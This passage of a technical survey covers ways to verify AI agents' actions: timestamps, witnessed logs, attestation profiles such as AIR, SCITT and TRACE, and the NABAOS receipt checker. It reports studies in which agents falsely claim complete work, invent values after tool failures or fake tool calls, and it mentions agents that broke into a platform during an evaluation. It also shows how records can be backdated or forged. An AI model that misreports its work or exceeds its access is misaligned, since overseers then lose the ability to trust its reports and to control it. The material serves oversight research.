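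Grigor and colleagues also assume that the host sees outputs before the verifier does. A vendor could read its trading agent's decision to sell, sell its own holdings first, and release the decision with a valid proof. The proofs don't prevent this, and Grigor and colleagues describe an agent free of such influence as a goal for future work.

### When a record was made, and in what order

The stock record carries the time 09:14:03 on 7 October 2026, but that time comes from the signer's own clock, so the vendor could write the record in November and date it October. The vendor could also reverse the sequence of events. If the agent placed a purchase order at ten o'clock and the manufacturer's budget office approved it at noon, a vendor that writes both records that evening can put the approval first. A hash chain fixes only the sequence in which the vendor wrote the records, which may differ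 from the sequence of events. An outsider can establish which event came first only if a third party received evidence between the two, such as a checkpoint at eleven that covers the purchase order but not the approval.

A *trusted timestamp* comes from a separate authority. The client sends the authority a hash of the record, so the authority doesn't have to see the record itself. The authority returns a signed statement that contains the hash and the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, sets out the format of the request and response.

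A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be older. To rule that out, the record has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the nonces and epoch identifiers described for quotes. A timestamp also doesn't show that the record is the only version. The vendor could obtain timestamps for two records of the same order, one for 200 units and one for 150, and later produce whichever suits it. A witnessed log makes this harder, because both versions would be in it.

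Witnesses can also serve as a timestamp authority. *tlog witness* requires each witness signature to include a time. In a checkpointed log, a record can't be newer than the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it, so the vendor can backdate it by at most the interval between checkpoints plus the time the witness takes to respond. With hourly checkpoints and a five-minute delay, that is 65 minutes. If a record dated 7 October first appears under a checkpoint from November, the auditor should give its date no weight.

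### Stolen keys and the log's clock

A thief who has the supplier's signing key can choose the date on a false receipt. Suppose someone steals the key on 1 March and the supplier revokes it on 5 March. On 8 March, the thief signs a receipt for an order that never took place and dates it 28 February. A verifier that compares the receipt's date with the revocation date will accept the receipt as older than the theft.

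Sello prevents this by rejecting receipts that entered the log after the revocation, because it uses the time that the log assigned, 8 March. Figuera presents the rule as new for transparency logs and agent receipts. Trusted timestamps already have a similar established use, showing that a signature was made before its key was revoked.

The rule leaves a gap between the theft and the revocation, so a false receipt that the thief logged on 3 March still passes. The supplier could have the registry list 1 March as the revocation time instead, but that would also invalidate the supplier's genuine receipts from those four days. Owners may also use a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so a check on the morning after the revocation could still accept a receipt that a later check would reject.

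The key that signs the vendor's checkpoints needs protection too. A thief who has it can add false entries, and the witnesses will sign any checkpoint that extends the existing history. The thief can't change what the witnesses have already seen, which is why Mih wants the witnesses to keep every checkpoint, not just the latest.

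## Evidence models and attestation profiles for agents

By now the auditor may hold a stock record from the vendor, a quote from a chip and a checkpoint from a log. To use them together, the auditor's software must determine who made each claim, what it is about and which key to verify it with. An *evidence model* is a general way to answer these questions. An *attestation profile* fixes the details for one use, such as the required fields and their encoding.

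### Three general models

| | Remote attestation (RFC 9334) | Signed statements in a log (SCITT) | Supply-chain statements (in-toto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | The machine under examination | An issuer, such as the vendor | Whoever carried out a step, such as a build service |
| What it concerns | The machine's state | Anything the issuer wants to state | A file with a given hash |
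| Who checks it | A verifier with reference values | The log, for form and signer; later the reader | The user's software, against a list of expected steps |
| Who relies on it | The party dealing with the machine | An auditor, customer or regulator | Whoever installs or runs the file |

RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the *passport* arrangement, the vendor's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to the manufacturer. In the *background-check* arrangement, the machine gives its evidence to the manufacturer, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result directly.

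A passport is convenient if one agent deals with hundreds of companies, because the verifier examines the machine once and every company can check the same result. But if the vendor replaces release 4.2 an hour later, the passport still describes release 4.2 until it expires. With a background check, the manufacturer gets a current answer from a verifier it chose. An auditor can also run a background check on stored evidence months later, when the verifier may know about chip flaws that nobody had found when the evidence was produced. But the verifier has to be online for each decision, and it learns which companies the agent deals with.

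Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an architecture from an IETF working group. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*, which runs a log. If the statement meets the service's registration policy, which might require a recognized issuer key, the service adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. A SCITT receipt confirms that the statement was logged, while most agent projects use "receipt" for the signed record itself. The policy covers only who may submit and in what form, so a false statement from a recognized issuer still gets a receipt.

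The in-toto framework was developed for software supply chains. Its statements have a *subject*, which lists files by name and hash, a *predicate type*, which names the type of claim, and a *predicate*, which contains the claim. For release 4.2, the subject would be the runtime's file with hash D, the predicate type would be build provenance, and the predicate would name the source code and the build service. The software's owner can also sign a *layout*, which lists the steps the file must go through and whose key must sign each one. If the layout requires a review by the auditor and no signed review covers D, the check fails.

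The three models work well together. The manufacturer can learn from an in-toto statement where hash D came from and who reviewed it. Remote attestation can establish that D was running, and a SCITT log can preserve both claims so that the signers can't quietly replace them.

### What a profile fixes

RFC 9334 does not define a data format. RFC 9711 (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines one, the *Entity Attestation Token* (EAT). An EAT is a signed set of claims. Common claims, such as a nonce or a hardware identifier, have standard names, and anyone can define more. An EAT can use JSON or CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON.

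EAT leaves many choices open because a phone and a server have different needs. Two products can both follow RFC 9711 and still be unable to read each other's tokens. A profile removes those choices by fixing:

- the claims a token must contain, and whether a verifier accepts extra ones;
- the encoding;
- the signature algorithm, and how the verifier finds the key;
- how the verifier can tell that the token is recent;
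- the verification steps, and what happens when one fails.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) identifies each hash function by a number from a public registry, but it mistakenly lists −44 as SHA-384. In the registry, −44 is SHA-512. A program that follows the profile would therefore interpret the same token differently from one that follows the registry.

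### The Attested Inference Receipt, field by field

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines an EAT profile for a single inference, meaning one run of a model on one input. The model runs inside a TEE, where software called the workload signs one receipt for each request. The purchase would produce three receipts, one each for the model's request to check the stock, its request to place the order, and its closing message. The receipt has no fields for tools, so the supplier's answer of 412 appears only as part of the prompt for the order.

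There are 16 required fields and two optional ones:

| Field | Contents | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer's name, which the operator chooses | Compare it with a list of accepted issuers |
| `iat` | The time the inference finished, in whole seconds | Reject receipts that are too old or dated in the future |
| `cti` | A random 16-byte identifier | Reject a receipt it has already seen |
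| `eat_profile` | A fixed name for this profile | Reject anything else |
| `eat_nonce` (optional) | 8 to 64 bytes from the client | Compare them with the nonce it sent |
| `model_id` | The operator's name for the model | Compare it with the expected name |
| `model_version` | The operator's version label | Read it as a label only |
| `model_hash` | SHA-256 of the model's weights | Compare it with an approved hash |
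| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | How the workload hashed the weights: one file, several joined files, or a list of file hashes | Recompute the hash from the weights |
| `request_hash` | SHA-256 of the request | Compare it with a saved request |
| `response_hash` | SHA-256 of the response | Compare it with a saved response |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | SHA-256 of the machine's quote | Match the receipt to a quote it has verified |
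| `enclave_measurements` | Three or four register values and the type of TEE | Compare them with the quote and with approved values |
| `policy_version` | A label for the workload's policy | Read it as a label only |
| `sequence_number` | A counter that restarts with the workload | Look for gaps within a session |
| `execution_time_ms` | How long the run took | Notice odd values |
| `memory_peak_mb` | The most memory the run used | Notice odd values |
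| `security_mode` | A label such as "FullAttestation" | Require a particular label |

The request and response hashes cover the exact bytes that the workload received and sent. Tsyrulnikov defines no canonical form for requests and responses, so a copy that a logging tool has reformatted won't match the hash.

Several fields only record what the workload reports about itself. Tsyrulnikov's example of a valid receipt lists peak memory as 0 megabytes, which is impossible for any model, yet the receipt passes every check. The label "FullAttestation" is no stronger evidence than these fields. The time comes from the machine's clock, which the host sets on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the two supported TEEs.

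Verification has four layers. The software first parses the receipt and rejects it if it exceeds 65,536 bytes, names another profile or uses any signature algorithm other than Ed25519. It then checks the signature, then the form of each field, and finally any policies the verifier has switched on, such as a maximum age or an approved model. It rejects a receipt that fails at any layer or contains an unknown or repeated field.

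None of these layers checks the quote. The platform policy compares only the type of TEE named in the receipt, not the register values. If the verifier had accepted an ordinary laptop's key, software on that laptop could therefore fill the registers with made-up values of the right length and pass all four layers. Tsyrulnikov explicitly warns against inferring from the signature alone that a receipt came from a TEE. The verifier has to obtain the quote, check it by the hardware platform's procedure, match it to `attestation_doc_hash` and confirm that it covers the signing key. This is the same defense as binding `k-3` to the quote, but the profile leaves the method to each platform.

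A machine with Intel TDX, the other supported TEE, has five measurement registers, but the receipt carries only three, so evidence about software measured into the other two has to come from the quote.

Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, tested its reference software on three cloud platforms in February 2026. One had an H100 GPU, although the profile has no separate field for a GPU's attestation report. The company also published ten test receipts, two valid and eight with deliberate faults. The same team wrote a second verifier in another programming language, which is weaker evidence of compatibility than a verifier from an outside developer would be.

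### Another format called AIR

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) also uses the abbreviation AIR, but for *AgentInteractionRecord*. Its version label, "air-1.0", is nearly the same as the "AIR v1" of Tsyrulnikov's receipt. A contract that requires "AIR v1 records" could let the vendor supply either.

Tsyrulnikov's workload signs a receipt for one model calculation in a TEE, while the operator in Emirdag's profile signs a record of one *material action*, without needing a TEE. Material actions include payments, contracts and hard-to-undo changes to outside systems. The order for 200 units would need a record, but a stock query alone normally wouldn't. If the query led to the order, the order's list of tool calls can include hashes of the question and answer, so that one signature covers both the query and the order.

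An independent *evidence custodian* runs the log. Each record contains a hash chain link that also covers the action's time and the agent's name:

linkᵢ = H(H(recordᵢ) ‖ linkᵢ₋₁ ‖ timeᵢ ‖ agent)

The signed header includes these values, so the custodian can check the sequence without reading the rest of the record. The custodian must refuse a record if its number or its link to the previous record is wrong.

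Emirdag claims that a gap in the numbers would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the actions. As with any consecutive numbering, that is true only if the attacker drops a record after numbering it. The profile also requires the operator to submit a record within 300 seconds of capturing it, but sets no limit on the delay between the action and the capture. The vendor could therefore submit a record today for an order it dates to last week, though a reader could see the delay.

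For payments, credit decisions and regulated data, the operator must redact at least one field and include a hash of the original value. The hash has no salt, so it doesn't hide a guessable value such as a price.

### Six drafts compared

Four more drafts cover related topics. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) defines claims about what an agent can do. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) specifies a format for recording an entire session. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) covers decisions to allow or block a request to a model. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) defines `evidence.action`, a chained record of an agent's actions.

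| Draft | Signer | Subject | Hardware | Log | Stated non-goals and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT profile for agents (Messous and colleagues) | The platform; each layer can have its own signer | An agent's model, training data and permissions | Recommended where available | None | A full inventory of the model's data and components |
| Capability claims (Huang) | The token's issuer; others can endorse it | What an agent can do, and under what limits | None required | None | None stated |
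| SCITT execution profile (Emirdag) | The operator | One material action | Protected key storage, but no TEE | Required, under an independent party | Whether the action was correct or legal; attacks on the model |
| Agent conversations (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele) | Not fixed | A session's messages, tool calls and reasoning | None required | Optional | The truth of the contents; protection against later denial without outside evidence |
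| AI attestation receipts (Chueayen) | The system that makes the decision | A decision to allow or block a model request | None required | None | Whether the decision was correct, safe or lawful; replacing hardware evidence |
| `evidence.action` (Msebenzi) | The operator | One action, including refused and failed ones | None required | A hash chain; outside witnesses optional | Which model acted; correct output; neutral attestation; delivery of goods |

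Messous and colleagues say that their claims are measurable, unlike Huang's "abstract capabilities". The two differ less than this suggests. Huang's sample token lists planning methods and permission to run code, which are declarations, but the draft also has a field for a hash of the model. Messous and colleagues also include declarations. Hardware can hash a file of weights, but it can't verify which data trained them or whether the operator deletes a customer's data after 24 hours.

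The nested tokens in their profile are more useful. The platform's owner can sign for the TEE, the operator for the agent and the model's developer for the model. The manufacturer then doesn't have to rely on the vendor to say which model the developer supplied. If one nested token fails, the verifier has to reject the whole set unless its policy allows partial trust.

Most of the drafts record hashes, but Birkholz, Heldt and Steele keep the text itself. An auditor could read the 412 directly, but the record might also contain passwords or personal data that passed through a tool. Their format also allows a summary, with the session's start and end times, in a part of the envelope that the signature doesn't cover, so someone could change the start time and the signature would still verify. Tsyrulnikov requires that part to be empty.

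Chueayen's receipt contains a hash of the request but nothing about the response. From an "ALLOWED" receipt for the order, the auditor would know that the vendor's system claimed to have let the prompt through to the model, but not that the model then ordered 200 units. Another required field contains an estimate of the money saved, in euros. Chueayen keeps it for compatibility with older software and forbids verifiers to treat it as proof of savings.

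Msebenzi distinguishes three results of verification. A chain is "VALID" if every check succeeds, "INVALID" if, for example, the signature doesn't match the published key, and "UNVERIFIABLE" if the software can't complete a check, such as when it can't find the key. The last two both count as failures, but an auditor would respond differently to a forged record than to an offline key server.

Each record can also refer to the permission that a gateway gave before the action. Msebenzi acknowledges that this reference points back to the record itself in the existing software, so it isn't evidence of any permission. Msebenzi also requires that anyone be able to detect a missing record from the remaining records alone. But a vendor that holds the key could still produce the valid four-record chain from the earlier example, and Msebenzi concedes elsewhere that such a signer can keep two histories.

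### Versions and standing

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft. It expires within six months unless the author posts a new version, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. All seven drafts are individual submissions, which no working group has adopted. Some name a working group at the top, and all state an intended status, but these only show what the authors hope for.

| Draft | Version | Expiry date | Intended status |
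|---|---|---|---|
| Tsyrulnikov | 01, March 2026 | 13 September 2026 | Informational |
| Messous and colleagues | 01, February 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Informational |
| Huang | 00, June 2025 | December 2025 | Standards track |
| Emirdag | 00, April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Informational |
| Birkholz, Heldt and Steele | 00, February 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Standards track |
| Chueayen | 02, August 2026 | 9 February 2027 | Informational |
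| Msebenzi | 00, July 2026 | 29 January 2027 | Informational |

The fields described above are from version 01 of Tsyrulnikov's draft. Tsyrulnikov has since posted version 02, which Chueayen cites. Huang's draft is the oldest and least developed, and it cites EAT as RFC 9248 instead of RFC 9711.

A company can still use an expired format, but nobody has promised to maintain it. The formats are also incompatible with one another. Emirdag uses a different signature algorithm from Tsyrulnikov, Chueayen and Msebenzi. Msebenzi uses the canonical JSON of RFC 8785, while Chueayen's similar rules treat some numbers differently. An auditor with records from three vendors in different formats might need three verifiers.

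### TRACE

The format with the largest backers is Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE). OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance. This should make it harder for OPAQUE to change the format for its own benefit.

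A TRACE record is an EAT. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the specification also takes its roles from RFC 9334 and uses SCITT to anchor records in a log. Each signed record links the hardware environment to the software, policies, data classification and tools the agent used. The hardware evidence can come from AMD's SEV, so the Fabricked attack and the other failures described earlier could undermine a TRACE record.

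TRACE is not a finished standard, despite the foundation's involvement. The package page for *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes it as a developer preview and warns of breaking changes before version 1.0. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but this figure doesn't show how many organizations use it, because automated builds often download the same package many times.

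Infosecurity Magazine reports that Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, said that if TRACE were generally adopted, people could control what agents are allowed to do and "prove what they actually did". The package page describes a record more narrowly, as evidence that an agent ran under a given policy in verified hardware, used data of a given classification, and called identified tools.

The authors of the drafts are more cautious about similar records:

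- **The signer may be wrong or dishonest.** Tsyrulnikov warns that a faulty or malicious workload can sign a well-formed receipt for data that never went through the model. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele add that an agent that controls its own recording can leave out or falsify entries.
- **The record may be incomplete or misdated.** Chueayen states that a valid receipt doesn't establish when it came into existence, that the named model ran or that the issuer recorded every decision. For each of these, the auditor needs other evidence, such as an independent log, a hardware quote or records that the issuer didn't write.
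- **The action may have been wrong.** Emirdag limits the evidence to what the operator recorded and excludes whether the action was correct or legal. Msebenzi points out that an operator can honestly record a harmful result.

TRACE's hardware evidence can meet some of these objections. If the quote covers the signing key and the chip is sound, the manufacturer has good evidence that release 4.2 made the record, which neither Chueayen's receipt nor Msebenzi's provides. But the record would still show only what release 4.2 recorded about calling `place_order`. The manufacturer would need other evidence to establish whether the supplier accepted the order, or whether the agent placed another over a connection that release 4.2 didn't monitor. Fulkerson's phrase is accurate only if "what they actually did" means "what the attested software recorded them doing".

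OPAQUE makes a better argument about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. OPAQUE said written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. Attested measurements could establish which controls the evaluators had loaded at the start, but the system would have to keep measuring them during the run to show that they were still working later.

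### Record-keeping duties

Several of these papers were written with legal record-keeping in mind. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 21 requires them to give authorities access on a reasoned request. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that buys washers for a factory would normally fall into neither group.

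Emirdag describes Article 12 as a rule about tamper-resistant logging, but the wording that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele quote from it requires only automatic recording. They also claim that all the frameworks they reviewed require protection against tampering, but their examples come from other rules, including the payment card standard and US federal requirements. An ordinary log might therefore satisfy Article 12. The reason to sign the log would be that an authority or a court is more likely to believe a signed one.

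Other rules that the drafts address have longer retention periods:

| Rule | Applies to | Requirement in the drafts' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least 6 months |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | Payment card systems | Protected audit logs, kept for 12 months, with 3 months immediately available |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cold storage |
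| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities firms | 3 or 6 years, depending on the record |
| MiFID II | EU investment firms | 5 years |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Logs good enough to reconstruct IT incidents |

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months. This can conflict with privacy law, since prompts and tool results often contain personal data that the operator should delete sooner. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele suggest storing personal data separately from the audit trail and keeping a cryptographic commitment to it after it is deleted. If the data is guessable, the commitment needs a salt, which the operator has to delete along with the data.

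No format makes its user legally compliant. Tsyrulnikov says a receipt doesn't provide regulatory certification, and Emirdag calls the legal mappings illustrative. Long retention gives an attacker more time to steal a signing key and backdate receipts, and Chueayen's format doesn't itself defend against this.

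## Checking an agent's report against the signed record

Even if the vendor's records are complete, the signatures verify, and release 4.2 produced every record, people at the manufacturer will mostly read the agent's closing message rather than the records. Whether they should believe that message depends on premise 6 of the earlier argument, that the agent's words match the record. In recent tests, agents' words often did not match the record.

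### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared what each agent had read with what it reported. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The reports from those 774 incomplete runs divide as follows:

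| What the report disclosed | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The report hid the gap in one way or the other in 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the highest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%.

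These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Developers have noticed the same behavior in their own models. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models), which include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors in its coding traffic. In 2025, OpenAI attributed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that rewarded attempts that only had to look successful.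 It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

Agents also invent values when a tool returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked for exact values, including stock quantities, and made every tool call fail. Their main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. In 14.1% of responses, the model either asserted a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened when the tool's reply had an error status, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the reply had the status "ok" and contained "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

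That result matters for signed records because the record of the stock query also has a status field. If the runtime copies "ok" from the supplier's reply, the vendor will sign a record marked `success` for a call that returned no number. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting such replies into explicit errors before they reach the model. They also found that adding an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before the answer cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%.

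The runtime sometimes contributes to an agent's false claim that it used a tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between 0% and 42.5% of these answers involved fabricated tool use, depending on the model. In nearly all the cases from proprietary models where no tool ran, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single output, and the runtime accepted the answer without carrying out the request. The call would then have no receipt, so a program that checked for one would expose the false claim.

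### How NABAOS checks a report

NABAOS, the system that Basu describes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, makes this comparison automatically. It borrows its categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways of coming to know something. The runtime makes the receipts described earlier, which include the number of results and selected facts from each tool's output. The rest of the process has four steps:

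1. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to label each factual statement by its source and to cite a receipt.
2. The model writes its answer, followed by the labels.
3. A checking program looks up the cited receipts, verifies their MACs and applies a different check for each label.
4. The user sees the answer with trust levels, which range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

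Suppose the purchasing agent writes a longer report than before: "The supplier's system shows 412 units in stock, so I ordered 200. That is double last month's order. The carrier's website gives a delivery time of two days. I found no complaints about this part. The supplier is reliable." The checks would be:

| Statement | Category | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows 412 units | Direct tool output | The cited receipt exists, its MAC verifies, and its facts include a quantity of 412 |
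| 412 units is a reason to order 200 | Inference | A receipt contains the 412 |
| The order is double last month's | Comparison | The comparison is valid |
| The carrier gives two days | Outside testimony | The runtime fetched a page from the carrier's website |
| There are no complaints | Absence | The search returned no results |
| The supplier is reliable | Ungrounded | None, so the program flags it |

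Basu argues that these labels are more useful than a simple pass or fail. If the agent writes that the supplier seems eager to sell, passing the claim would present a guess as a fact, and failing it would discard what may be a sensible reading of the supplier's messages. Labeling the claim "inference" lets the reader decide how much weight to give it.

Several checks are weaker than the table might suggest. The check on an inference shows only that the 412 exists. It doesn't test whether 200 was a sensible number, and Basu explicitly leaves errors of reasoning out of scope. The check on testimony shows that the runtime fetched the carrier's page, but not that the page gives two days. The preprint's account of the checking program describes no procedure for comparisons.

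The claim "I ordered 200" is also direct tool output, but it is harder to check than the 412. The facts in a receipt come from the tool's output, while the 200 was in the arguments, which the receipt stores only as a hash. If the supplier's confirmation repeats the quantity, the program can check the claim against it. If the confirmation contains only an order number, the program needs a saved copy of the arguments.

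Checking an absence claim against the number of results in the receipt can reject a true claim or accept a false one. If the supplier's system returns one record with a quantity of 0, the agent can truthfully report that there is no stock, but the claim fails the check because the receipt shows one result. If the agent searches for the wrong product code and gets no results, it can falsely report that the supplier has no stock, and the claim passes.

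The receipt format also has a flaw, because its MAC doesn't cover the result count. Basu states that changing the count would invalidate the MAC, but his formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone who can edit the stored receipts could therefore change the 412 to 500 without the key, and a false report of 500 units would pass. The hash of the output would expose the change only if somebody had kept the output and compared it. Including the count and the facts in the MAC would fix this.

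If an outside agent makes its own tool calls, the runtime can't produce receipts for them, so NABAOS fetches the cited web pages again, repeats calculations, checks that dates are consistent and looks up important facts elsewhere. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with less than 15 for checking receipts.

### The test and its numbers

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. He planted an error in 1,200 of them, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and left the other 600 correct. He reports that the system detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the correct scenarios. The corresponding figures were 45% and 12% for asking the model twice and flagging any differences.

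| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A claim that a search found nothing, although it returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as direct tool output | 82.3% |
| A cited source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These figures don't fit together. Each type of error appears in 200 scenarios, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%, not 91%. A rate out of 200 also has to be a multiple of 0.5%, and none of the six is. For example, 94.2% of 200 is 188.4 scenarios. Averaging several runs could produce such fractions, but the preprint doesn't mention repeated runs, and averaging wouldn't explain the gap between 87% and 91%. The figures for a text-pattern matching method that Basu compares with NABAOS have a similar discrepancy. Its overall rate is 35%,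 but its rates by type average 24.5%.

The 94.2% for invented tool calls is also odd because Basu planted each error by inserting a reference to a call that did not exist, and he calls the check deterministic. A program that looks up a missing identifier should fail to find it every time. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, studied a different failure, in which models try to call nonexistent tools or use arguments that no tool accepts. A simple lookup rejected all 322 bad calls, which Iyer acknowledges follows from how the lookup works. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) likewise describes a test of MAC checks as a test of whether the software works, since a correct check rejects every mismatched code.

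If the 94.2% figure is right, the misses probably happened before the lookup, when the program had to decide which call a sentence referred to. A model may write "I checked the stock" without citing a receipt, and the program has to interpret the sentence. Labels are missing often enough to matter. Basu reports that about 92% of responses from Claude, 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open models included them. But he doesn't say whether missing labels caused the misses, which a bug in the program or a mistake in the table would also explain.

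Even correct figures would show only that the checks work on the errors they were designed for, not how often they would catch the errors that real agents make. The planted errors closely match the fields in the receipts, since a wrong count contradicts the result count and a wrong fact contradicts the list of facts. Basu accepts that real errors may be subtler and differently distributed.

Two-thirds of the test scenarios contained an error, which also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. At the reported rates, about 98% of the alarms in the test were correct. If only 5% of an agent's reports contained an error, the same rates would produce about 46 correct alarms and 38 false ones per 1,000 reports, and people might start to ignore the alarms.

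The preprint has a single author and reports no independent repetition of the test. It announces the release of the benchmark and software but omits the address where others could get them.

Its reference list is a further reason for caution. The entries for six related systems refer to real work, but all six have the wrong title and at least five have wrong authors. For Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, and for the activation fingerprints of Ong and colleagues, the preprint's short descriptions are still roughly right. Others are wrong on the substance:

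- The preprint states that a verifier needs a GPU to use TensorCommitments. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, designed the system so that it doesn't.
- It describes SVIP as a detector of tampering and hallucination. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, use a model's internal values to test whether a provider ran the promised model. Basu's "SVIP-style" comparison is a classifier based on features such as how many claims a response contains, so its 68% detection rate tells us nothing about SVIP.
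- It presents VerifierQ as a way to assess factual correctness, but *VerifierQ* (2024) concerns mathematical reasoning.

The wrong references and inconsistent totals are a good reason to treat the 91% as unconfirmed, although the wrong references don't invalidate the design. Comparing each entry with the work it cites would have caught the reference errors.

### Errors that a receipt doesn't reveal

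Suppose the supplier's answer had contained one more field:

`{"quantity":412,"reserved":380,"sku":"A-17"}`

The agent reports 412 units in stock, which matches the record, but only 32 are available to buy. If it writes "412 units are ready to ship", the number still matches but the sentence is false. A program that compares numbers would pass both statements, especially if whoever wrote that tool's software had not listed `reserved` among the facts to copy. Basu concedes that a receipt may not capture the distortion in a subtly misleading paraphrase.

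An agent can also leave a whole call out of its report. It might ask three suppliers for a price, order from the most expensive and mention only that one. NABAOS can list receipts that the report doesn't cite, so the two other quotes would appear on the list. But an agent may make hundreds of calls, and most of them don't belong in a short report. The cheaper quotes would be hard to find among directory listings and repeated searches.

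A program can find important omissions if someone decides beforehand what the report must cover. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the agent had to review every file, so software could compute from the tool calls which ones it had missed. The manufacturer could require the agent to list every quote it received. This doesn't help with an unwelcome result nobody thought to ask about, such as a safety notice the agent came across while looking up the part.

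Inferences labeled as observations are hard to catch because the model that writes the report also assigns the labels. Suppose the agent reads that the supplier "usually ships within three days", writes that the order will arrive on Friday, and labels this claim as direct tool output. The receipt lists no delivery date, so the program has to judge whether the claim paraphrases something in the output. Basu acknowledges that a model that consistently mislabeled its inferences could evade this check. Such a model still couldn't cite a nonexistent call or change a count without contradicting the receipts.

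There is some evidence that models fill in simple labels accurately. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, when the model declared that retrieval had failed, the response was an honest report of the failure at least 99.7% of the time. Of the responses that left out the required label, 46% to 49% contained a made-up or unusable value, so a missing label is a warning. But stating whether a tool returned a value is much easier than sorting every sentence of a report by its source. Some responses in the tests also had a correct failure label followed by a false explanation.

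A second model can look for misleading wording, but it needs to see the evidence. Sethi and colleagues cite work in which no judging model scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files the agent had read, so it only had to decide what the report claimed about them. For numbers, a simpler precaution would be to have the agent write a placeholder that refers to the receipt and let ordinary software insert the number. The agent then couldn't misquote the number, but it could still describe it misleadingly.

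### Whether grounding matters more than proof of computation

Basu argues that people who use a personal assistant worry about whether its statements are true, and rarely about whether somebody has swapped the model. A proof that the model ran correctly is slow to make and doesn't show that the statements are true, as with the invented delivery date in the earlier example.

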